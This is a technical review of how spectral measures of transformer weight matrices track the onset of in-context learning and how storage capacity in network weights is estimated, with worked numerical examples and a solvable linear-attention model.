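# Spectral signatures of in-context learning and capacity analysis of memory in neural network weights

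## In-context learning, weight matrices and storage capacity: the basic concepts

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to infer a task from examples in its prompt and perform it without changing its weights. A language model that receives "bread → pain, sea → mer, milk →" and continues with "lait" has inferred from two examples that the task is translation into French. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the network retains from its training data. Two bodies of research bear on how in-context learning relates to this stored information. In the first, researchers track the singular values and eigenvalues of a network's matrices during training and look for signs of when in-context learning appears. In the second, researchers use theoretical neuroscience and statistical physics to calculate how many memories a network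 of a given size can hold.

### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, followed by the query (3, 2). If the rule is linear, the two examples determine its multipliers, 2 for the first coordinate and −1 for the second, so the answer to the query is 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4. The next prompt may use different multipliers, so a network that does well on many such prompts has to work out the rule each time.

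Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on prompts of this form with 20 coordinates per input. On their error scale, always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. Their network, with 9.5 million weights, had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, close to that of least squares, the best possible method for the problem. Recall of rules from training cannot account for this accuracy. Training included 32 million rules, and the best match among them for a new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2. When they cut the training set to 10,000 rules, the best match would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the network did about as well as before.

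In-weight memorization is the storing of facts or particular training tasks in the parameters during training. A model relies on it to complete "The capital of France is" without any examples in the prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the contrast with in-context learning. Its in-weight predictor uses only the query, for which it looks up an entry in a learned table. Its in-context predictor takes a weighted average of the labels in the prompt, with more weight on examples that resemble the query. For each input, a gate selects the predictor with the lower expected error. Table entries become accurate for inputs that are common in the training data, so the gate selects the in-weight predictor for them. It selects the in-context predictor for rare inputs, provided that the prompt contains relevant labels.

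Real networks do not always fit either definition. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters from prompts that allowed either strategy. To tell the strategies apart, one test swapped the two labels in the prompt, so that following the prompt and following the training would give opposite answers. The networks followed the prompt early in training but later went back to the pairings they had been trained on, which means that in-context learning can fade. Even then, they used the stored pairing only when the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt, which is a hybrid of the two strategies. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) sets a stricter criterion for in-context learning, requiring that a model still complete the task after random vectors have replaced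 the learned vectors for some of the words, because those learned vectors are themselves stored knowledge.

### Attention heads and induction heads

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which each layer updates by adding to it. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head's computation separates into two operations, each with its own matrix.

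The query-key or QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where the head attends. For the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the head computes a score $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The output-value or OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies. The head adds the following to the current token's vector:

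$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

With the attention weights fixed, this is a linear function of the token vectors, so linear algebra applies to it.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given the sequence "A B ... A", it predicts B. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it, which adds a record to B's vector that A came just before. At the second A, the later head's QK matrix matches A against that record, so the head attends to B. Its OV matrix then copies B's information to the current position and raises B's probability as the next token. One layer is not enough because B's initial vector has no record of the preceding A for the second A to match.

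The mechanism is visible in the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and found that, in suitable coordinates, a single diagonal band of large entries dominates each weight matrix. For a simplified version, they proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional space during training, however large the model. Three of these dimensions are enough to form the induction head, and the loss falls as the weights grow along them.

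### How in-context learning appears during training

The classic account of the onset is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They measured in-context learning in language models without choosing a particular task, by comparing the average loss at the 500th token of a passage with the average loss at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that makes good use of context has a lower loss late in the passage. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

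In models with two or more layers, this gap was under 0.15 nats at first (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on. Models of very different sizes ended with about the same gap. The rise was large enough to appear as a bump in the overall training loss, and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

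Two experiments by Olsson and colleagues give evidence that induction heads caused the change, beyond the fact that the two coincided. In the first, they altered the architecture so that each token's key, the vector against which a head matches its query, could include information from the previous token. This removed the need for a second layer, and one-layer models then acquired in-context learning, while deeper models acquired it earlier. In the second, they removed individual heads from trained models and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their largest models, for which they had only 15 snapshots of training, so the evidence there is mostly correlational. A common cause is also possible, since the bump might mark the point at which a network first learns to combine its layers,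 with induction heads as one of several results. The steady gap of 0.4 nats afterwards is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the loss at the 50th token keeps falling and other mechanisms may be needed to maintain the gap.

Grokking is a different kind of transition that comes later in training, when a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The usual example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2. Mainali and Teixeira (2025) show such a case in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, where the error on the training sums drops early and the error on unseen sums drops much later. The prompt contains no worked examples, and the change is in how the weights solve one fixed task. The same matrix measurements can track both kinds of transition.

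### Singular values and eigenvalues

These measurements start from a geometric fact about matrices. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and apply it to every point on a circle of radius 1. The result is an ellipse. Half the length of its long axis is about 6.71 and half the length of its short axis about 2.24, and these two numbers are the singular values of $M$. Inputs along the direction (1, 1) end up on the long axis, which points along (1, 3). Inputs along (1, −1) end up on the short axis, along (3, −1). Scaled to length 1, the input directions are the right singular vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the output directions are the left singular vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of these pieces:

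$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top}$$

Every matrix has such a decomposition. In an OV matrix, each piece describes one operation of the head, which takes the component of the attended token's vector along $v$, multiplies it by $\sigma$ and writes the result along $u$. The set of singular values is the spectrum of the matrix. A head usually works in 64 or 128 dimensions, even when the token vectors have thousands, so its QK and OV matrices have at most that many nonzero singular values. Measures such as the effective rank describe how evenly their sum is spread across them.

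An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or flips without turning it, $Mv = \lambda v$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The matrix above has eigenvalues 3 and 5, which differ from its singular values. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test for copying. They multiplied out the whole path from an attended token through the OV matrix to the model's predictions to get a matrix that maps tokens to tokens. A positive eigenvalue of this matrix corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's probability. Positive and negative eigenvalues balance in a random matrix, but in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model they were clearly skewed towards positive values. Induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both the QK and OV sides, as the mechanism requires. Elhage and colleagues did not regard the test as proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues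 and still lower the probability of some attended tokens.

The data have a spectrum as well. If input vectors average to zero, their covariance matrix is the average of $x x^{\top}$. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries record how far the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors are the perpendicular axes of the cloud of data points, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. With covariance

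$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

the eigenvalues are 9, along (1, 1), and 1, along (1, −1), so the cloud is three times as wide in the one direction as in the other. In the experiments of Garg and colleagues all directions had equal variance. Mainali and Teixeira let the variances differ, and in their model training picks up the high-variance directions first.

### Bits, entropy and storage capacity

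A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy extends this to unequal odds. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, since its outcome is easier to guess. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Storage capacity is the largest number of patterns or associations that a network can store while meeting a stated criterion for recall. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) reviews the neuroscience tradition, in which memories are stored in the strengths of the connections between neurons, and capacity is the number of memories that the network can still retrieve later. In the memory models of the 1980s, interference limits capacity because all memories share the same connections and each new one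 disturbs the rest.

The simplest case is the perceptron, a single output neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the sum exceeds a threshold. It has stored a set of labelled patterns if it gives the right label for each, which is possible only if a flat boundary separates the active patterns from the inactive ones. Fusi recalls a proof from 1962 that the perceptron's learning rule finds such a boundary whenever one exists. How many patterns the perceptron can store depends on the criterion. With two inputs, the boundary is a straight line, which can separate three points under every possible labelling as long as the points do not lie on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, 14 of the 16 labellings work, and the two that give opposite corners the same label fail. The capacity is therefore three if every labelling has to succeed and at least four if most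 of them are enough, so two capacity figures can be compared only when they use the same criterion.

The number of patterns a network stores can be converted into bits. A random yes-or-no label carries 1 bit, so a perceptron that reproduces 1,000 random labels holds 1,000 bits about them in its weights. Dividing this total by the number of weights gives bits per parameter. One estimate for language models is about 3.6 bits per parameter, well below the 16 or 32 bits that computers commonly use to store each weight.

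### What the weights, the prompt and the activations hold

The word "memory" has several meanings in this literature. It can refer to information stored in the weights, which stays the same from one prompt to the next, or to information in the prompt, which is available only while the prompt is present. In the regression task of Garg and colleagues, for example, 40 examples supply 800 input coordinates without changing any weights. Elhage and colleagues liken the dimensions of a transformer's token vectors to memory, meaning the temporary contents of a computation, which depend on the prompt as much as on training.

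Separability is a property of activations, the vectors that a network computes while it processes an input. Researchers take the activations for different groups of inputs, such as pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, and test whether a perceptron can separate the groups. The resulting measure, called "manifold capacity", uses the same mathematics as storage capacity, but the perceptron is added for the test and is not part of the network. High separability is not evidence of a large memory, because a wide layer of random, untrained weights can make many inputs separable without having stored anything about them.

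The first question is what we can learn about the onset of in-context learning from the spectra of weight and activation matrices. The second is how much the parameters can store. The two are connected by the gate that Chan and colleagues describe, which favors the prompt wherever stored knowledge is poor. In their analysis, stored knowledge is poor because training examples are scarce. Whether too little storage capacity in the weights would have the same effect is a further question.

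## How the spectrum of a matrix is measured

A weight matrix in a language model can have thousands of singular values, so researchers who track it through training usually reduce them to one number at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The ordinary rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, is a poor choice because a value of 0.001 adds as much to it as a value of 100. Most alternatives measure how evenly the values share their total, but they weight large and small values differently. Their results can differ widely even for a matrix with only four singular values, such as 4, 2, 1 and 1.

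### Effective rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a form of rank that changes smoothly, so that numerical optimization could minimize it. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares:

$$\text{erank}(M) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

In the example the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is 1.21 nats, and the effective rank is 3.36. The effective rank ranges from 1, for a matrix with a single nonzero singular value, to the ordinary rank, which it reaches only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

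Roy and Vetterli also interpret the number in terms of how many coefficients are needed to describe random vectors. Suppose the vectors vary along four perpendicular axes with variances 4, 2, 1 and 1. One vector has four coefficients, and the product of $R$ independent vectors has $4^R$. Most of these are negligible, and about $3.36^R$ of them are enough when $R$ is large.

Multiplying a matrix by a constant or rotating it leaves the effective rank unchanged. Training could therefore replace every singular vector, and so change what the matrix does, without changing its effective rank. The measure is also sensitive to a long tail of small singular values. A matrix with one singular value of 100 and a hundred values of 1 has an effective rank of 20, although the top value accounts for 99% of the sum of squares. If the small values are noise, then noise has raised the effective rank from 1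 to 20.

### Stable rank and participation ratio

The stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square:

$$\text{srank}(M) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 22/16, or 1.38, for the example and 1.01 for the matrix with the long tail. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, consider singular values that halve at each step (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). The stable rank of such a matrix never exceeds 4/3, while its effective rank approaches 4 as the matrix grows.

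The stable rank compares a matrix's output for random noise with its output for the input it amplifies most. An input of length 1 along the first right singular vector produces an output with squared length $\sigma_1^2$. Random noise with variance 1 in every direction produces an output with expected squared length $\sum_k \sigma_k^2$. The stable rank is the second quantity divided by the first. Replacing the first input with any other input of length 1 gives a ratio at least as large.

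Small errors in the entries barely affect the stable rank, but it depends heavily on the largest singular value. Ipsen and Saibaba show that deleting a column can raise it, which cannot happen with the ordinary rank. For example, if a matrix has nine singular values of 1 and one of 3, its stable rank is 2. Deleting the column that produces the 3 raises the stable rank to 9, while the ordinary rank falls from 10 to 9.

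The participation ratio uses all the values. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial with examples from personality research, defines it for the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a covariance matrix:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

For a weight matrix $W$, the counterpart of $\lambda_k$ is $\sigma_k^2$, an eigenvalue of $W^{\top}W$. The participation ratio in the example is then $22^2/(256+16+1+1)$, or 1.77. If $r$ of the singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $r$. Small singular values have little effect because the formula squares them a second time.

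### Why the measures disagree

Del Giudice shows that these formulas belong to one family, based on a generalization of entropy by Alfréd Rényi. For shares $p_k$ and an order $q$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_k p_k^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes the exponential of the ordinary entropy. At $q = 2$ it is the participation ratio, and as $q$ grows without limit it becomes one divided by the largest share. A higher order gives more weight to the large values. There is a separate choice between computing the shares from the singular values and computing them from their squares. The example gives six different answers:

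| Order | Shares from singular values | Shares from squared singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.36 (effective rank) | 2.28 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 1.77 (participation ratio) |
| Infinite | 2.00 | 1.38 (stable rank) |

Squaring alone lowers the effective rank from 3.36 to 2.28, so a paper that reports an "effective rank" has to state which version it used. Del Giudice recommends order 1 for general use and order 2 for a more conservative estimate. He advises against the infinite order because it discards all but the largest share.

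The measures can also move in opposite directions, so whether a matrix has become "lower-dimensional" can depend on the measure used. If training changed the singular values from 4, 2, 1, 1 to 4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, the effective rank would rise from 3.36 to 3.44 while the stable rank fell from 1.38 to 1.32. The effective rank rises because the lower three values have become more even. The stable rank falls because their squares add up to less while the largest value is unchanged.

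### Marginalized effective rank

Mainali and Teixeira use the effective rank to look for modes that a network learns one after another. In the simplest version of this process, four singular values start at 1 and grow to 4 in turn:

| Singular values | Effective rank | Effective rank without the first mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 3.17 | 3.00 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 3.30 | 2.38 |
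| 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The effective rank falls as the first mode grows, then rises again without a separate dip for the second mode. Leaving the first mode out of the calculation reveals that dip. The marginalized effective rank is calculated by removing modes one at a time, in the order they are assumed to have been learned, and recomputing the effective rank after each removal. Mainali and Teixeira report dips of this kind near the onset of in-context learning in small transformers.

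If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, removing the largest leaves shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and an effective rank of 2.83. This is lower than the 3.36 for all four values, even though the remaining values are more even, because the maximum possible effective rank has dropped from 4 to 3. We can therefore compare the timing of curves with different numbers of modes removed, but not their heights.

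The weak point is the assumption about the order of the modes. In the solvable model of Mainali and Teixeira, the variances of the data determine which mode comes first, but in an ordinary transformer nobody knows the modes in advance. If a researcher removes the largest singular value at every checkpoint and another value overtakes it partway through training, the calculation starts removing a different direction. A dip is also ambiguous, because it can come from one value growing or from the others shrinking.

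### The power-law exponent

Another approach describes the upper end of the spectrum by assuming that the density of the eigenvalues $\lambda = \sigma^2$ follows a power law, $p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$, above some threshold. With $\alpha = 2$ the density falls by a factor of 100 when $\lambda$ increases tenfold, and with $\alpha = 4$ it falls by a factor of 10,000. A smaller exponent therefore means a heavier tail, with a larger share of very large eigenvalues. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) draws on a theory by Martin and Mahoney that links smaller exponents to better generalization.

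To estimate the exponent, researchers often use the Hill estimator. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, write it for eigenvalues sorted in ascending order as

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k}\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of eigenvalues counted as part of the tail. The squared values in the example are 16, 4, 1 and 1. The estimate is 1.72 with $k = 1$ and 1.48 with $k = 2$. Four values are far too few for a real fit, but the dependence on $k$ also exists in large matrices.

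The shape of the matrix also affects the exponent. Hu and colleagues give the example of the last layer of an image classifier, a 512 × 100 matrix, which can look badly trained only because it is far from square. To correct for this, they cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of one fixed shape, pool the blocks' eigenvalues and fit the exponent to the pool. They tested the correction by using the exponents to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights deleted, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) was 79.42 with corrected exponents and 96.02 with uncorrected ones. The correction helps in practice, but this is only indirect evidence that the exponent measures learning.

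A more basic problem is that the tail may not follow a power law at all, and the Hill estimator still produces a number when it doesn't. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied the estimator to the large singular values of trained networks and concluded that their distribution does not, in general, follow a power law.

### The random baseline

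None of these numbers is evidence of learning until we know its value for a matrix that has learned nothing. Training starts from random weights, and a large matrix of independent random entries has a predictable spectrum. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives it. For an $m \times n$ matrix with $m \le n$, whose entries have mean zero and standard deviation $s$, all the singular values lie between two edges when the matrix is large:

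$$\sigma_{\pm} = s\left(\sqrt{n} \pm \sqrt{m}\right)$$

Between the edges they form a continuous bulk with density

$$\rho(\sigma) = \frac{1}{\pi m s^2 \sigma}\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 - \sigma^2)(\sigma^2 - \sigma_-^2)}$$

With $s = 0.02$, the bulk of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix runs from 0 to 1.26, and that of a 1,000 × 4,000 matrix from 0.63 to 1.90. The law also gives baselines for the summary measures. A random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has an effective rank of about 800, a participation ratio of about 500 and a stable rank of about 250. For a random 1,000 × 4,000 matrix, the participation ratio is about 800 and the stable rank about 440. Two layers with different shapes can therefore differ greatly on these measures before any training.

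Singular values outside the edges are called outliers, and researchers read them as signs of learning. In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) plotted a spectrum during training. It matched the law almost exactly at the start, and by the 200th batch of data it had begun to exceed the prediction near the upper edge. By the 400th, a persistent group of large values lay beyond the edge. In their equations, however, the random element in training pushes neighbouring singular values apart even when the loss supplies no direction, so a spectrum can widen without any learning. They describe the density they derive for trained networks as having power-law tails, but it contains the factor $e^{-c\sigma^2}$, where $c$ is a positive constant, so it falls faster than any power law.

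Checking for outliers can miss a weak learned component, which can remain inside the bulk. The law also applies only to matrices with independent entries. The entries of a product of two random matrices are not independent, so a head's QK or OV matrix needs its own baseline, which a researcher can compute from the product at initialization or from simulated random factors.

### Small singular values

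Thamm and colleagues found that most singular values of trained networks agreed with random-matrix predictions, and that only the singular vectors with the largest singular values clearly differed from random ones. These results supported the view that learned information is confined to the top of the spectrum. They later revised that view for transformers.

In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow analyzed three published language models: BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices had more large outliers than attention-output matrices ($W_O$ in the OV product), whose spectra stayed close to the random prediction. Some matrices in the feedforward layers, which process each token's vector separately between the attention steps, had outliers both above and below the bulk. Only a non-square matrix can have outliers below the bulk, because the bulk of a square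 matrix extends down to zero.

To find out whether the outliers reflected the data, Staats and colleagues compared the right singular vectors of each matrix with the eigenvectors of the covariance of its inputs. They scored each singular vector by its closest match among the eigenvectors, where 1 means the same direction. In one feedforward matrix of BERT, the vectors at both ends of the spectrum scored above 0.5, and scores were considerably lower in the bulk. A random vector in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. During Pythia's training, the vectors with the largest singular values were aligned with the data after 1,000 updates, while those with the smallest became aligned much later.

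They then sorted the singular values of every Pythia matrix of a given type by size into ten equal groups, set one group to zero and measured the increase in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth increased perplexity the most. In the feedforward matrices with outliers at the lower end of the spectrum, however, removing the smallest tenth increased it more than removing a group from the middle.

A third test used fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning did not measurably change the final accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed these values after fine-tuning instead. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. Another possible explanation is that a network that loses part of its weights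 before fine-tuning has a chance to compensate during it.

Their appendix shows why damage from removal does not establish that the removed part was learned. They trained an image classifier while keeping its first two layers at their random starting values. Setting 80% of the total singular value in those layers to zero reduced the network to guessing. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network with those layers trained only from 53.5% to 50%. The layers above the untrained ones had come to depend on the details of random matrices that contained nothing learned. Alignment with the data is therefore better evidence that small singular values carry learned information, and the removal tests serve as support. If small values do carry it, the stable rank and the participation ratio are poor tools for detecting that information, because small values hardly affect either.

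### Subspace distance

All the measures so far leave out the directions of the singular vectors. Mainali and Teixeira propose a subspace distance that compares the matrix at time $t$ with its final state:

$$d(t) = \min_A \left\lVert A\,M(t) - M(\text{final}) \right\rVert$$

Multiplying by $A$ on the left combines the rows of $M(t)$. The distance is zero when such combinations can reproduce every row of the final matrix, whatever the singular values are. In principle, this separates when a network learns the right directions from when it learns their strengths.

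The definition fails for most square matrices. If $M(t)$ is square and invertible, setting $A = M(\text{final})\,M(t)^{-1}$ makes $A\,M(t)$ equal to $M(\text{final})$, so the distance is zero. A random square matrix is almost certainly invertible, so the distance is zero from the first step of training, before the network has learned anything.

The distance is informative when the rank is low, as it is for a head's QK and OV products. With 512-dimensional token vectors and a 64-dimensional head, the rows of each product span at most 64 of the 512 dimensions. Combinations of random rows can account for only about one eighth of the squared norm of an unrelated final matrix, which leaves a distance of about 94% of its norm. The distance can fall from there as the rows come to span the same directions as the final matrix's rows.

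For matrices of nearly low rank, the measure works only if the researcher treats tiny singular values as zero or limits the size of $A$, and the definition includes neither step. For example, if the final matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and an earlier one has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), the distance is 0.8. Changing the earlier matrix's second row to (0.0008, −0.0006) barely alters the matrix but makes it invertible, so the distance drops to zero, with an entry of 800 in $A$.

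With the products written as $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, the distance tracks only the directions of the tokens that a head attends to and reads from, so it can be zero while the query-side directions or the head's output directions are still changing. The distance is also zero at the last checkpoint by definition, so the curves must decline towards the end, and only the timing of the decline is informative.

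### Choices that change the result

Measuring products instead of raw matrices can reverse a finding. Suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both have singular values 2 and 1, so each has a stable rank of 1.25. If their strong directions coincide, the product has singular values 4 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.06. If the strong direction of one aligns with the weak direction of the other, the product has singular values 2 and 2 and a stable rank of 2. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise the stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum. The results of Staats and colleagues are for raw matrices, so they do not directly apply to QK and OV products.

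Averaging can hide a change in a few heads. If the effective rank of one head out of eight drops from 40 to 20 and the others stay at 40, the average falls only to 37.5. Mainali and Teixeira average their curves over matrices and layers, so we cannot tell from the curves alone whether a dip comes from one head or many.

Rescaling individual rows or columns of a matrix can also change the relative sizes of its singular values, whereas rescaling the whole matrix multiplies them all by the same factor. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 has a participation ratio of 1.22, which becomes 2 if each row is first scaled to length 1. Transformers usually multiply each coordinate of a layer's input by a learned factor. Including these factors in the weight matrix gives a different spectrum from leaving them out, although the model computes the same function.

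Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, has a similar effect. On its own it leaves the effective rank unchanged because it scales every singular value equally. Combined with learning, it shrinks unused directions while learning maintains the useful ones. If the singular values 4, 2, 1, 1 become 4, 2, 0.5, 0.5, the effective rank drops from 3.36 to 2.87 even though no new direction has grown. The edges of the random bulk also move, so Staats and colleagues fit them to each matrix's current variance instead of its starting variance.

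The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely we can time changes during training. In the run that Olsen and colleagues plotted, large outliers appeared within 400 batches, and in Pythia the top directions matched the data by the 1,000-update checkpoint. Someone who saved the weights only every 1,000 updates could not tell which change came first, because both would already have happened by the 1,000-update checkpoint.

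## A solvable model: in-context regression learned one eigenvector at a time

In a small enough network, we can calculate all of training and compare a spectral measure with what the network has learned. Mainali and Teixeira do this for a transformer reduced to a single attention layer, trained on regression tasks like those of Garg and colleagues. In their solution, the network learns the task in stages, and the covariance of the inputs determines when each stage happens.

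### From the prompt to a prediction

Each prompt has $N$ examples and a query. An input $x_n$ is a vector of $D$ coordinates with covariance $\Sigma$, and its label is the vector $y_n = B x_n$. The matrix $B$ is the task, and it changes from one prompt to the next. Stacking each input on its label gives the prompt matrix, with zeros in place of the missing label:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

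The layer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax and takes the score divided by $N$ as the attention weight. If $e_n$ is the $n$th column and $e_q$ the query's column, the head adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n W_{OV}\, e_n \left(e_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_n\right)$$

to the query's column, and the lower half of the result is the prediction $\hat y$. Only four blocks of the two weight matrices affect that lower half:

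$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} U & G \\ \cdot & \cdot \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} \cdot & \cdot \\ C & V \end{pmatrix}$$

$U$ compares the query with an example's input and $G$ compares it with the example's label. $V$ copies the label and $C$ copies the input.

If $C$ and $G$ start at zero, they stay there as long as the tasks $B$ and $-B$ are equally common. Switching from $B$ to $-B$ reverses the sign of every label and of the prediction error. The gradient for $C$ is the error times a factor without labels, so it also changes sign and averages to zero over the two tasks. The gradient for $G$ is the error times a factor that contains two labels. Their sign changes cancel, so the factor stays the same and this gradient also averages to zero.

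The predictor is then

$$\hat y = V B\, \hat\Sigma\, U^{\top} x_q, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n x_n x_n^{\top}$$

In a long prompt, $\hat\Sigma$ is close to $\Sigma$, so setting $V$ to the identity and $U$ to $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the correct answer, $B x_q$. The weights store the inverse input covariance, which is the same for every prompt, and the prompt supplies $B$.

### A pair of equations for each mode

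Take coordinates along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, with variances $\lambda_i$. Suppose that every task has the same eigenvectors, so that $B$ only multiplies coordinate $i$ by a random number $b_i$ with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that $U$ and $V$ start out diagonal in these coordinates, with entries $u_i$ and $v_i$. They then stay diagonal, and in a long prompt the prediction for coordinate $i$ is $\lambda_i a_i$ times the correct value, where $a_i = u_i v_i$ is the strength of the mode. The loss, taken as half the expected squared error, splits into one term per mode:

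$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i \left(1 - \lambda_i a_i\right)^2$$

Prompts of finite length add noise, because $\hat\Sigma$ varies from one prompt to the next. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, calculate the average of $\hat\Sigma^2$ for normally distributed inputs. If each mode carries its own share of this noise, the term $\lambda_i a_i$ in the gradient becomes $\gamma_i a_i$, with

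$$\gamma_i = \lambda_i + \frac{\lambda_i + \sum_j \lambda_j}{N}$$

Gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$ on the summed loss of $P$ tasks then follows two coupled equations per mode:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \eta P \lambda_i^2\, u_i (1 - \gamma_i a_i), \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} = \eta P \lambda_i^2\, v_i (1 - \gamma_i a_i)$$

The variance is squared for two reasons. Queries have small components along a low-variance direction, so errors there add little to the loss. The examples in the prompt also have small components along it, so changing the strength of the mode has little effect on the prediction.

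Multiplying the left equation by $v_i$ and the right one by $u_i$ gives the same result, so the difference $v_i^2 - u_i^2$ never changes during training. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations reduce to one for the strength:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = 2\eta P \lambda_i^2\, a_i (1 - \gamma_i a_i)$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it approaches a ceiling. Growth stops at the fixed point $a_i^* = 1/\gamma_i$. From a starting strength $a_i(0)$, the solution is

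$$a_i(t) = \frac{a_i^*}{1 + \left(a_i^*/a_i(0) - 1\right) e^{-2\eta P \lambda_i^2 t}}$$

The mode reaches half its final strength at

$$t_i = \frac{\ln\left(a_i^*/a_i(0) - 1\right)}{2\eta P \lambda_i^2}$$

The differences in timing come mostly from the variances, because timing depends on the inverse square of the variance but only logarithmically on the starting strength.

### An example with two modes

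Let the variances be 2 and 0.5, with 20 examples per prompt and a starting strength of 0.001 for both modes. Then $\gamma$ is 2.225 for the strong mode and 0.65 for the weak one, and the fixed points are 0.449 and 1.538. With time measured in units of $1/(\eta P)$, the growth rates are $2 \times 2^2 = 8$ for the strong mode and $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$ for the weak one. The strong mode reaches half its final strength at 0.76, and the weak mode at 14.7. A fourfold difference in variance makes the growth rates differ by a factor of 16. The learning times differ by a factor of 19 because the weak mode also has further to grow.

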